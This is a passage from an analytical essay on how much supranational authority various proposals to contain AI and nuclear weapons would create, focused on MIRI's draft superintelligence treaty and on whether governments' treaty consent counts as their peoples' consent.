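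In 2009 the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that a world without nuclear weapons would be calm. He pictured a dozen countries with plans to rebuild their weapons quickly, each afraid in a crisis that another had already started. A country that expected to lose the race would have a reason to bomb its rival's factories with conventional weapons. The attacks on Iran make this worry more concrete, because Iran's ability to enrich uranium was the main reason for the attacks and did not deter them. But Iran faced two opponents that already had nuclear weapons, while Schell had in mind countries that could all rearm at about the same speed, which nobody has tried.

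Under his argument, abolition requires much less authority. Inspectors need to notice rearmament in time, but the other states can then punish it by rearming themselves, without a world army or a vote. This works only against states that fear retaliation, not against accidents or groups that want everyone to die. It also fails if the first dangerous use could end the contest at once, because the other states would have no time to rearm.

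### Which technologies need little authority

The regimes that work despite having little authority are those that control technologies for which p × L > G is easy to satisfy. It helps if the plants are large and distinctive, and if only a few producers matter, because governments can watch them, pay them or offer them a better business. It also helps if the plants have little connection to the rest of a country's economy or armed forces, since inspectors then learn few secrets they don't need. A uranium enrichment plant is fairly separate in this way, much more so than a shipyard, a software company or a biology laboratory.

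The most important condition for compliance may be that states gain little from cheating. Chemical weapons are easier to make than nuclear ones, and the chemical industry is spread across the world, but most governments were willing to destroy their stocks because masks and suits can protect soldiers and most armies have better weapons. Nuclear plants are fewer and easier to find, yet a handful of governments have wanted the bomb badly enough to put up with years of sanctions. But a low gain isn't enough when detection is very unlikely. Biological weapons had doubtful military value, and the Soviet Union still built them on a huge scale because it expected nobody to find out.

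How much failure is tolerable also differs. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett separates weakest-link problems from those that depend on everyone's combined effort. Protecting the ozone layer depends on combined effort, and illegal factories that released CFC-11 for several years delayed the layer's recovery only slightly. One similar failure to contain an engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

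It is difficult to separate the effect of the technology from that of the treaty's design, because there are only six regimes and the technologies that are easier to control may also have attracted better treaties. But the failures call for different remedies. Inspectors with a right of entry, which states can grant by treaty, would probably have made the Soviet biological programme much harder to hide. Without the Russian veto, the investigators in Syria could have kept working. In North Korea, the inspectors had found the evidence and the Security Council had the authority to act. Unless it had its own army, a new body with all five powers would still have needed governments willing to risk a war or send their own soldiers.

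## How much authority proposals to contain AI would create

No treaty in force bans or limits the development of powerful AI. In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Governments have not done so, but several groups have described how such limits could work, and one of them even specified the voting rules.

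The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. In a conference version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

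They want the halt to cover every country because a single country that continued development could defeat it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What members would give up

Companies make an AI model by training it, which means doing a huge number of arithmetic operations on data to adjust the model's internal numbers. The MIRI draft counts those operations:

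- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must report the training in advance, let inspectors review their code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission.
- Above 10^24, nobody may train a model, apart from possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. By then, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could use only 10^23 more operations to train them further. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

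Inspectors cannot see computation from outside, so the draft controls the chips that do it. It measures a cluster's power in H100s, a specialised AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, each member would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. At realistic speeds, someone with a cluster just under the limit could secretly train a model that needed permission (10^22 operations) in about a week, but would need about two years to train a banned one (10^24 operations).

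Large clusters are easy to find because they fill buildings and use enormous amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find small clusters, governments would need sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and police work. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for Taiwan to join an agreement as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

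The draft would also require members to stop research on much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and serve as auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

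The NPT gives inspectors no comparable control over what scientists may study. The nearest precedent the draft cites is American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Under the draft, each government would punish its own researchers, though Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

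### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both countries would have to agree on every decision to act, including whether to admit a third member. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its actions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the training limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

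The Council would have little power over its own two members. If Chinese intelligence suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, a challenge inspection there would need American agreement, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention the accused state cannot refuse one. The United States could also block any penalty against itself. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely mainly on its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned.

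Both countries would, however, give up a great deal of control over AI training. Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A Chinese official could therefore stop a Californian company from training a fairly small model, and an American official could do the same to a company in Shanghai. Few states have given a rival government such power over private firms on their own territory.

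Other members would have much less say. Brazil, for example, could send the Council recommendations, which the Council could ignore. If the United States and China both agreed, they could lower the training limit, ban more kinds of research, cap the world's production of AI chips or amend the agreement, and the change would bind Brazil immediately. They could also order Brazil to hand over chips if they found it had broken the rules. The Montreal Protocol can also bind members against their will, but it gives them a vote.

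The Council would therefore be a supranational authority for Brazil, but closer to an ordinary arms-control treaty between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where the power over AI lies, and that two governments can adapt the rules faster than a hundred can. Both points are reasonable, and the NPT also gives a few states special privileges, but its five nuclear powers cannot rewrite it on everyone else's behalf.

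MIRI researchers have also published a version with a stronger common body, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The body's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and would make most decisions by majority vote. Eight members could vote to send inspectors to Nevada over American objections, although the United States would still have to approve each inspector and might use that power to stall. A conference with one vote per country would set policy and the budget, and any country could block an amendment to the main text.

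Brazil would be much better off under this second version. The United States and China would have more reason to stay out, because they would lose their vetoes. Neither draft can work without both countries, so the version that gives other countries a say is probably also harder to bring into force.

### What would happen to states that refuse or leave

A member of the MIRI agreement could leave on 12 months' notice, on the same grounds as in the NPT. During those 12 months it would have to send abroad or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under supervision. North Korea left the NPT with its reactor intact, but a country that left this agreement would be allowed to keep almost none of its AI industry, so the right to leave would be worth much less.

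Members could not sell AI chips or the machines for making them to states that never joined, unless the technical body made an exception. The draft goes further than any of the regimes for older weapons. If a member had credible evidence that any state was working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, it could take "Protective Actions" against that state. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was doing and why, could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and would have to stop once the danger had passed.

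No one would vote on an attack beforehand. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a state outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons.

The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose Indonesia never joined and used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a translation model for its own languages. Under the agreement, members could treat this as grounds for an attack, though they would find it hard to argue that bombing was a proportionate response to a small, harmless model.

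Even if using force were justified, the agreement might not make it legal. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Lawyers dispute how far the right covers attacks that have not happened yet. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, and where the Charter conflicts with another treaty, the Charter prevails. Outsiders would therefore know from the clause what to expect from members, but it would give members little legal authority over outsiders.

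Scher and colleagues argue for stating the threat openly because a threat that everyone understands deters better. In the condition p × L > G, the prospect of being bombed makes the penalty L very large for a weak state. It has less effect on the United States or China, which could retaliate. Whether those two comply depends mostly on G, what a government thinks it would gain by cheating. If its leaders believe that superintelligence would kill them too, G is negative and they have no reason to cheat, but if they believe they could control it, G might be larger than any penalty. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat "illusory", but a government that disagreed with them about the danger would still see a reason to cheat.

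Such a government could also move fast, because the draft leaves existing data centres standing. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours, and a hundred times that in about 12 days. A country that threw out the inspectors would give the others little time to respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Another option in the draft is for American and Chinese officials to install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, which would be a very strong power over property.

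### Why cheaper training would require more authority

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. This estimate measures training, not the price of using a finished model, which can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit.

If a capability takes C operations today and the number needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

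C / r^t

The table applies this to a model that initially takes 10^24 operations to train, with r = 3. The last column gives the size of the cluster that could train it in two years.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster that could do it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
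| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 of an H100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 0.07 of an H100 |

An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. After three and a half to four and a half years, an ordinary PC could therefore train the model that had needed 16 H100s at the start. PCs also get faster, which would bring the date forward.

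The fewer chips a dangerous AI requires, the more people inspectors have to watch. Only a few companies and governments own 100,000 AI chips, and a treaty can give inspectors access to their buildings. A well-funded university laboratory may own 16, so if 16 were enough, governments would need to register small buyers and have the power to search their premises. If a PC were enough, they would have to monitor people's homes. The danger would then move from Bostrom's Type 2a, in which powerful states race each other, towards Type 1, in which almost anyone can cause a disaster. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

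Scher and colleagues propose a research ban as the alternative. If it slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, a PC would need between 15 and 19 years to catch up. Governments would watch some thousands of researchers instead of hundreds of millions of computers, which seems worthwhile if the ban works. But a single discovery can undo years of that delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at a factor of 3 a year. A discovery like that might take a few people and a small cluster, and inspectors would have trouble noticing it.

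These dates depend on two uncertain numbers. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model. If it takes 10^27 today, a thousand times the limit, a PC could not do it until roughly six years later. The estimate of a factor of three a year is also old for a field that moves this quickly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. At a factor of ten a year, a PC could train the 10^24 model after about two years.

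AI systems may also do the forbidden research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people run the models they had. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. If they are right, inspectors would also need to know what people ask existing models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking that a data centre is not training a new one.

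### Other designs

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who were then running OpenAI, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Their agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether the project met safety standards. If the agency closely copied the IAEA, it would depend on the UN Security Council to punish violations.

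An AI inspection system modeled on the nuclear one would be harder to enforce. The NPT concentrates its inspections on states without nuclear weapons, none of which has a veto in the Security Council. The leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have one, so a report against either would probably lead to nothing. Scher and colleagues add that standards are of little use when nobody, including an international standards body, knows how to make very advanced AI safe. A defender could answer that inspectors would at least discover who was building what, and that states might agree to tougher rules once they trusted the inspections. Nuclear inspections developed in roughly this way.

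Joint AI projects differ greatly in how much authority they would create. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. According to the memo, they must otherwise depend on whichever countries control the best AI or risk falling behind. The partners would have authority only over their own project. It might give them more influence over a later treaty, but in the meantime it would add another developer to the AI race.

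In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the opposite, a single multinational consortium with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal resembles the 1946 plan for atomic energy and shares its advantage that any other project is itself a warning sign. But the members would still have to find and stop outsiders, as in the MIRI draft, and the consortium could itself cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

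Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a simpler arrangement in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Countries would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence against anyone outside the group who tries to build it. He describes no common body. Such a treaty could rest entirely on state consent, and countries could start with the narrow supply of advanced chips. However, each member would have to decide for itself whether another had cheated, which is likely to go badly between the United States and China. Miotti also warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor.

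A fourth design needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would spy on the project, then corrupt its training with cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

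This design needs no agreement on voting or inspections, so it could operate while governments distrust each other, but it therefore lacks much of what makes an agreement stable. The rivals would have no shared definition of a bid for dominance, and a government might mistake a large civilian project for one. Each government would also have an incentive to hide or bury its data centres, which would make spying less reliable. After the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium, and sabotage of a data centre could similarly lead a government to continue its programme in secret. Deterrence also works less well against a project that fits in a laboratory than against one that needs a visible building.

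The table scores each design on the five powers. The MIRI draft has two rows because it treats the United States and China so differently from other countries.

| Design | Inspect | Decide by majority | Act directly on people or property | Punish | Bind outsiders and leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, over the United States and China | Yes, but either can block a challenge inspection | No. Both must agree | Yes. Each side's inspectors can stop training in the other country | Only if both agree | Leavers must give up large chip clusters |
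| MIRI draft, over everyone else | Yes | No. Two states decide for all | Yes. Inspectors can stop training | Yes. Surrender of chips, calls for sanctions | In effect, through force by individual members |
| MIRI researchers' second version | Yes | Yes, in a council of 15 | Yes. The agency can pause training | Yes, by majority | Same as the first draft |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Yes | Yes, on its board | No | Weak. Report to the Security Council | No |
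| Pooled project | No | If the partners choose | Only over its own project | No | No |
| Exclusive consortium | Members would have to | If the members choose | Yes. Runs the only permitted project | Members would have to | Intended, through members |
| Threatened sabotage | By spying | No | By attack | By attack | Yes, by force and with no common body |

The designs that could stop a determined holdout all rely on particular states to do it, and none gives a common body its own army. Sabotage and the MIRI draft would therefore have a similar effect on a country that refused to join, since a great power might bomb its data centres under either. The draft would at least tell that country the limits, oblige the attacker to stop at some point, and offer the country a way to join and keep some chips.

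### What governments and companies support

Most of the measures under discussion in late 2026 were national. A government that requires its own AI companies to get a licence before they train or release a model creates no authority above states. It uses the same power it uses to license drugs or aircraft, and other governments remain free to do nothing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours national rules of this kind. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

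A power to block training would matter a lot because many of the leading companies are American, but it would not bind a Chinese company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow down. This is a good reason to have someone else choose the speed, though a self-interested proposal can still be sound. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay.

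A country can use its own rules to put pressure on foreigners it has no power to bind. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants every country to shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. *Statement*, by the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), also calls for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. A company that lost its European customers would have a strong reason to comply, just as states outside the Montreal Protocol had a reason to join. Exclusion would not affect a military project that has no customers.

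The UN General Assembly discussed stronger measures in September 2026. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution", according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain levels of capability. Of the five powers, this suggests inspection at most. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) pointed out that the United States and China were not among the signatories. Britain, France and Russia were also absent. The Netherlands did sign, and as the home of ASML it has more influence over the chip supply than its size suggests.

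The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre. The day after that, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments could do all of this through an intergovernmental body or without any international body.

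Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what it calls a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November, saying that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Each government could pursue these aims at home, so the compact would not require an authority over states. It would also leave each government to judge its own companies, unless the independent checks were international.

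President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The MIRI draft cannot start without the United States, so it cannot go ahead while this opposition lasts. Other countries could still exclude American products or build their own models, and any country could threaten sabotage without the agreement of others.

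MIRI's researchers reply that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis. They suggest a gradual path in which the United States and China first begin tracking chips at home and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then warn each other of large training runs, test ways of verifying limits and finally negotiate the limits themselves. The early steps need no authority above either government, which makes them much easier to accept. But if all these steps took four years and training efficiency kept improving threefold each year, inspectors would eventually have to look for clusters 81 times smaller than at the start.

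## Whether a government's consent counts as its people's consent

If a treaty limiting AI came into force tomorrow, presidents and ministers would have signed it and some parliaments would have approved it, but nobody would have asked most of the people who had to obey it whether they agreed. Whether their governments could agree on their behalf depends on what consent is and how far one person can give it for another.

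### Consent to an ordinary state

John Locke gave the classic account of political consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can subject a person to political power "without his own consent". Some people consent expressly, such as by swearing an oath. Others consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or merely travelling on its roads. Once people have formed a community, each must accept what the majority decides, because a community that needed everyone's agreement could hardly ever act.

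Locke also limited what a government may do with the consent it has received. Rulers can make leagues and alliances with other countries, but the legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people gave it power "to make laws, and not to make legislators". An ordinary arms treaty would be allowed under this rule, but a treaty that let an international council write new rules for a country's citizens probably would not, unless the people themselves had approved the transfer.

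David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that almost every government began in conquest or usurpation, and that few subjects believe they ever consented to their government. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. Even in the English revolution of 1688, by Hume's count, a majority of 700 people decided for nearly ten million.

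Hume also thought that political obedience didn't need consent. He argued that people should keep promises and obey governments for the same reason, which is that society would collapse if they didn't, so tracing obedience back to a promise adds nothing. The same reasoning could justify obedience to a containment authority that people need for survival, whether or not anyone voted for it. But Hume was defending established governments that people were used to obeying, and he warned against violent innovations. His argument supports a new authority less strongly when it has yet to prove useful.

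Simmons asked when silence counts as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). If a chairman says that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections, he can take silence as agreement, because the members know that he is asking, have time to answer, and lose little by objecting. People living in a country are hardly ever in that position, since the main way to refuse is to give up their home and work and move abroad. Voting doesn't show consent either, because it lets people choose who governs them but doesn't let them refuse to be governed.

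Simmons concludes that few people have consented even to their own state. Naturalised citizens who swear an oath are the clearest exceptions. He does not infer that everyone else may ignore the law, since they often have other moral reasons to do what it requires.

### Whether a world body needs more consent than a state has

If most French people have never consented to the French state, it seems unfair to require their consent to an agency that only inspects uranium. This defence of the agency works against anyone who thinks an authority needs the literal agreement of every person. Among eight billion people somebody will always refuse, so that standard would forbid every authority, including all existing states.

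However, a world body may still need some form of consent. Simmons could answer that neither France nor the agency has the right to rule. People who think France does have that right usually point to what it offers in place of original consent. French voters can remove their president, and French courts can overrule him. An agency whose directors voters can't remove offers much less. Holding a world body to what decent states actually provide would be fairer than demanding original consent, but many designs for containment would fail that test too.

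Founders of a new authority can also ask for people's consent before it starts work, which France can no longer do. Between 1898 and 1900, the Australian colonies held referendums on joining a federation, although few women or Aboriginal people could vote.

Rhode Island's ratification of the US Constitution shows how such a process can go wrong. The state's voters rejected the Constitution by more than ten to one in a 1788 referendum that many supporters boycotted. A state convention then ratified it by 34 votes to 32 in May 1790, under heavy pressure from a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island that the US Senate had passed days earlier.

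How much power the authority has also matters. A body that can only close uranium mines takes much less from people than a state that taxes, conscripts and imprisons them, so it arguably needs less consent from them. But nobody could move beyond the reach of a world authority, whereas an unhappy citizen of France can move to Belgium.

### How consent thins between the voter and the council

A person who voted in Britain's July 2024 general election might later live under an AI treaty like the stronger of the two versions written by MIRI's researchers. In that version, a council of 15 states makes most decisions by majority vote.

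Labour won 63 percent of the seats in that election with 34 percent of the votes. Turnout was about 60 percent, so roughly one registered voter in five chose the party that formed the government. Probably few of them were thinking about international control of AI.

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties. Parliament normally has 21 sitting days to object, and the House of Commons can block ratification, but no law requires a vote. If a treaty requires changes to British law, Parliament also has to pass an act. Members of Parliament cannot amend the treaty, so they have to accept or reject the whole text.

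The treaty would set up an agency whose unelected staff would settle the details, such as which training methods count as safe. Each government would send one delegate to the council, where any eight members could adopt a decision. If the British delegate voted against a new rule and lost, British companies would still have to follow it, even if British voters and their government had opposed it too.

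A defender could point out that a law applies even in constituencies whose member of Parliament voted against it. Locke thought that anyone who joins a community accepts this. But British voters who dislike a law can replace the whole majority in Parliament at the next election, while on the council they could replace only one vote in fifteen.

Simple arithmetic shows how little support a decision could have. If turnout is t, and a proposal has to win just over half the votes at each of k stages, the smallest share of the electorate that can carry it is about

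t × (1/2)^k

Suppose turnout is 60 percent and there are three stages, each decided by a bare majority: voters choose a representative in each district, the representatives choose a government, and governments of equally large countries vote on the council. The smallest share of eligible voters whose support could carry a council vote is then 0.6 × 1/8, or 7.5 percent. Unequal populations can lower it further. Because many countries are tiny, two-thirds of the UN's members could contain only about 8 percent of the world's people, so a two-thirds vote could have the support of only that share even if all of them agreed.

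These are extreme cases, and most decisions that pass through several votes have much broader support. Many people who don't vote would not object either. Still, a measure can win approval at every stage while very few people want it, so the approvals alone are weak evidence of popular consent.

A long chain of delegation can work if the people at the start of it keep control. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether an AI could legitimately govern, and draws on research into central banks, courts and regulators. According to Rost, delegation to such bodies works because voters or legislators can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Anyone can look up the inflation rate and decide whether a central bank is doing its job. An agency that inspects weapons plants or AI laboratories has to keep much of what it learns secret,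 which makes its performance harder for voters to judge.

### Where courts have drawn limits

Judges in several democracies have had to decide how much power a government can give up by treaty. In 1986 Ireland's parliament approved the Single European Act, a treaty that extended majority voting in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and committed members to cooperate on foreign policy. Raymond Crotty, an economist, went to court to stop ratification, and the Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) ruled in his favour. According to The Irish Times' *A quarter of a century of voter power*, the judges split three to two against the treaty but upheld the act that implemented it in Irish law.

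The judges objected to the part on foreign policy, as a minister told the UK Parliament (1987). That part mainly required governments to consult one another and try to agree, whereas the majority votes that the judges allowed could overrule Ireland. But Irish voters had approved membership of the Community in 1972, and the judges treated more majority voting as growth within the organisation those voters had joined. Foreign policy lay outside that organisation. The government could conduct it on the people's behalf but could not give away the freedom to make it.

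Ireland therefore held a referendum on 26 May 1987. About 70 percent voted in favour on a turnout of 44 percent, so about 31 percent of the electorate voted yes. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland* (2023) quotes a senior Irish judge who calls popular sovereignty the cornerstone on which "the entire referendum edifice is constructed".

In *Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others* (2012), the Supreme Court of Ireland applied the same rule to a later treaty, which created a rescue fund for countries that use the euro. The judges let the government ratify it without a referendum because Ireland had agreed to a particular policy and to a maximum contribution of about €11 billion, which nobody could raise without its approval. By this reasoning, an AI treaty with a fixed limit on training would be fairly easy for an Irish government to accept. A treaty that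 let a council lower the limit later, over Irish objections, would look much more like giving up control over policy.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a similar position in its judgment of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon, which enlarged the powers of the European Union. The judges found the treaty compatible with the German constitution but stopped ratification until parliament passed a law strengthening its own role. One clause of the treaty let governments move a subject from unanimous to majority voting without a new treaty, unless a national parliament objected within six months. The judges ruled that parliament's silence was not enough and that Germany's representative could agree to such a change only after parliament passed a law approving it. Their reasoning resembles Simmons's point about tacit consent, applied to a legislature.

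They also held that the Union could not decide the extent of its own powers, that sending German soldiers into action required parliament's approval, and that Germany could join a European federal state only if the German people adopted a new constitution. A containment authority that could widen its own mandate or order German troops to attack a holdout state would break these rules.

In the United States, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) dealt with decisions that countries make after ratifying a treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol meet every year to decide how much methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, each country may still use for critical purposes. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons and agreed that countries should take existing stocks into account. The Natural Resources Defense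 Council, an environmental group, argued that the government had violated these decisions by permitting too much new production. Its expert expected the exemption to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

The D.C. Circuit replied that agreements 189 countries had reached after the treaty's ratification were not "law" that a federal court could enforce. If they were, either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, or it had let a treaty change without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court thought this would raise serious constitutional problems and read the statute to avoid them, so it did not rule that such delegation is always forbidden.

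The ruling also leaves open the status of the protocol's formal "adjustments", by which members can tighten limits through a two-thirds vote. Congress had included those adjustments in its definition of the treaty, and both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the government to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and no stricter one. American legislators had therefore agreed only to a schedule they could read, not to whatever other countries might decide later.

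*Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, identifies potentially important implications for how the United States carries out other treaties. If an AI council lowered its training limit and Congress did nothing, the United States might be in breach of its international obligations, yet an American company that ignored the new limit would have broken no American law. Judges can protect voters' consent in this way, but doing so makes containment slower and less reliable.

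### Governments that hold no free elections

Under international law, a government can bind its country to a treaty whether or not it represents its people. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a head of state, head of government or foreign minister to commit a country without showing that anyone elected them. A treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter, but not because a party to it is a dictatorship. A democratic government that replaces the dictatorship normally remains bound by the treaty.

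South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, when most of its people could not vote in national elections, so the government's consent was not theirs. The white minority government had built the country's six nuclear bombs and given them up without most South Africans' consent. Nelson Mandela's elected government kept the commitment after 1994, so South Africans can fairly say that they have since endorsed it through representatives they could remove. Still, no sensible person would have wanted the minority government to keep its bombs until the first free election.

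The case shows that a treaty can benefit people who never agreed to it. An unelected government's promise is also useful to other countries, because it gives them something to verify and a reason not to attack. These are good reasons to make treaties with such governments, but they don't make the ruler's signature count as the people's consent.

This difficulty affects most of humanity. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, estimated in its 2025 *Democracy Report* that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies. The figure depends on how one classifies countries, since it counts India as an autocracy even though the governing party lost its majority in the 2024 election. But no reasonable classification would count China as a democracy, and containing AI or nuclear weapons without China would be close to pointless. An authority that covered the whole world today could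 have the consent of most states but not, in any strict sense, of most peoples.

### Two governments that make rules for everyone

The main MIRI draft would give control of AI to a council of the United States and China, which together have about 21 percent of the world's population. Of these people, only the Americans, about 4 percent of humanity, can vote their government out. The other 79 percent of humanity would have no representative on the council.

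Scher and colleagues could answer that a country like Brazil would join by its own choice, through a government that Brazilians elected, knowing that the two powers could change the rules. The state would have consented, but Brazilians would have approved only the first set of limits and would have to live with any that followed. A country that never joined would not have consented to anything, yet members could still bomb its data centres under the draft's terms.

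Such open-ended consent has a precedent. In ratifying the UN Charter, every member agreed to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, which is how Resolution 1540 came to bind states that had never signed the weapons treaties. But the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, so even all five permanent members together have to persuade at least four of the ten elected ones, whereas the United States and China would not have to persuade anyone else.

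A revised draft could give other members more say without taking away either superpower's veto. For example, a stricter limit could lapse after two years unless a majority of the other members approved it. Brazilians would still have a weak voice, since their government would have one vote among many, but it could at least vote against renewing a rule.

### Whether a state's consent is necessary

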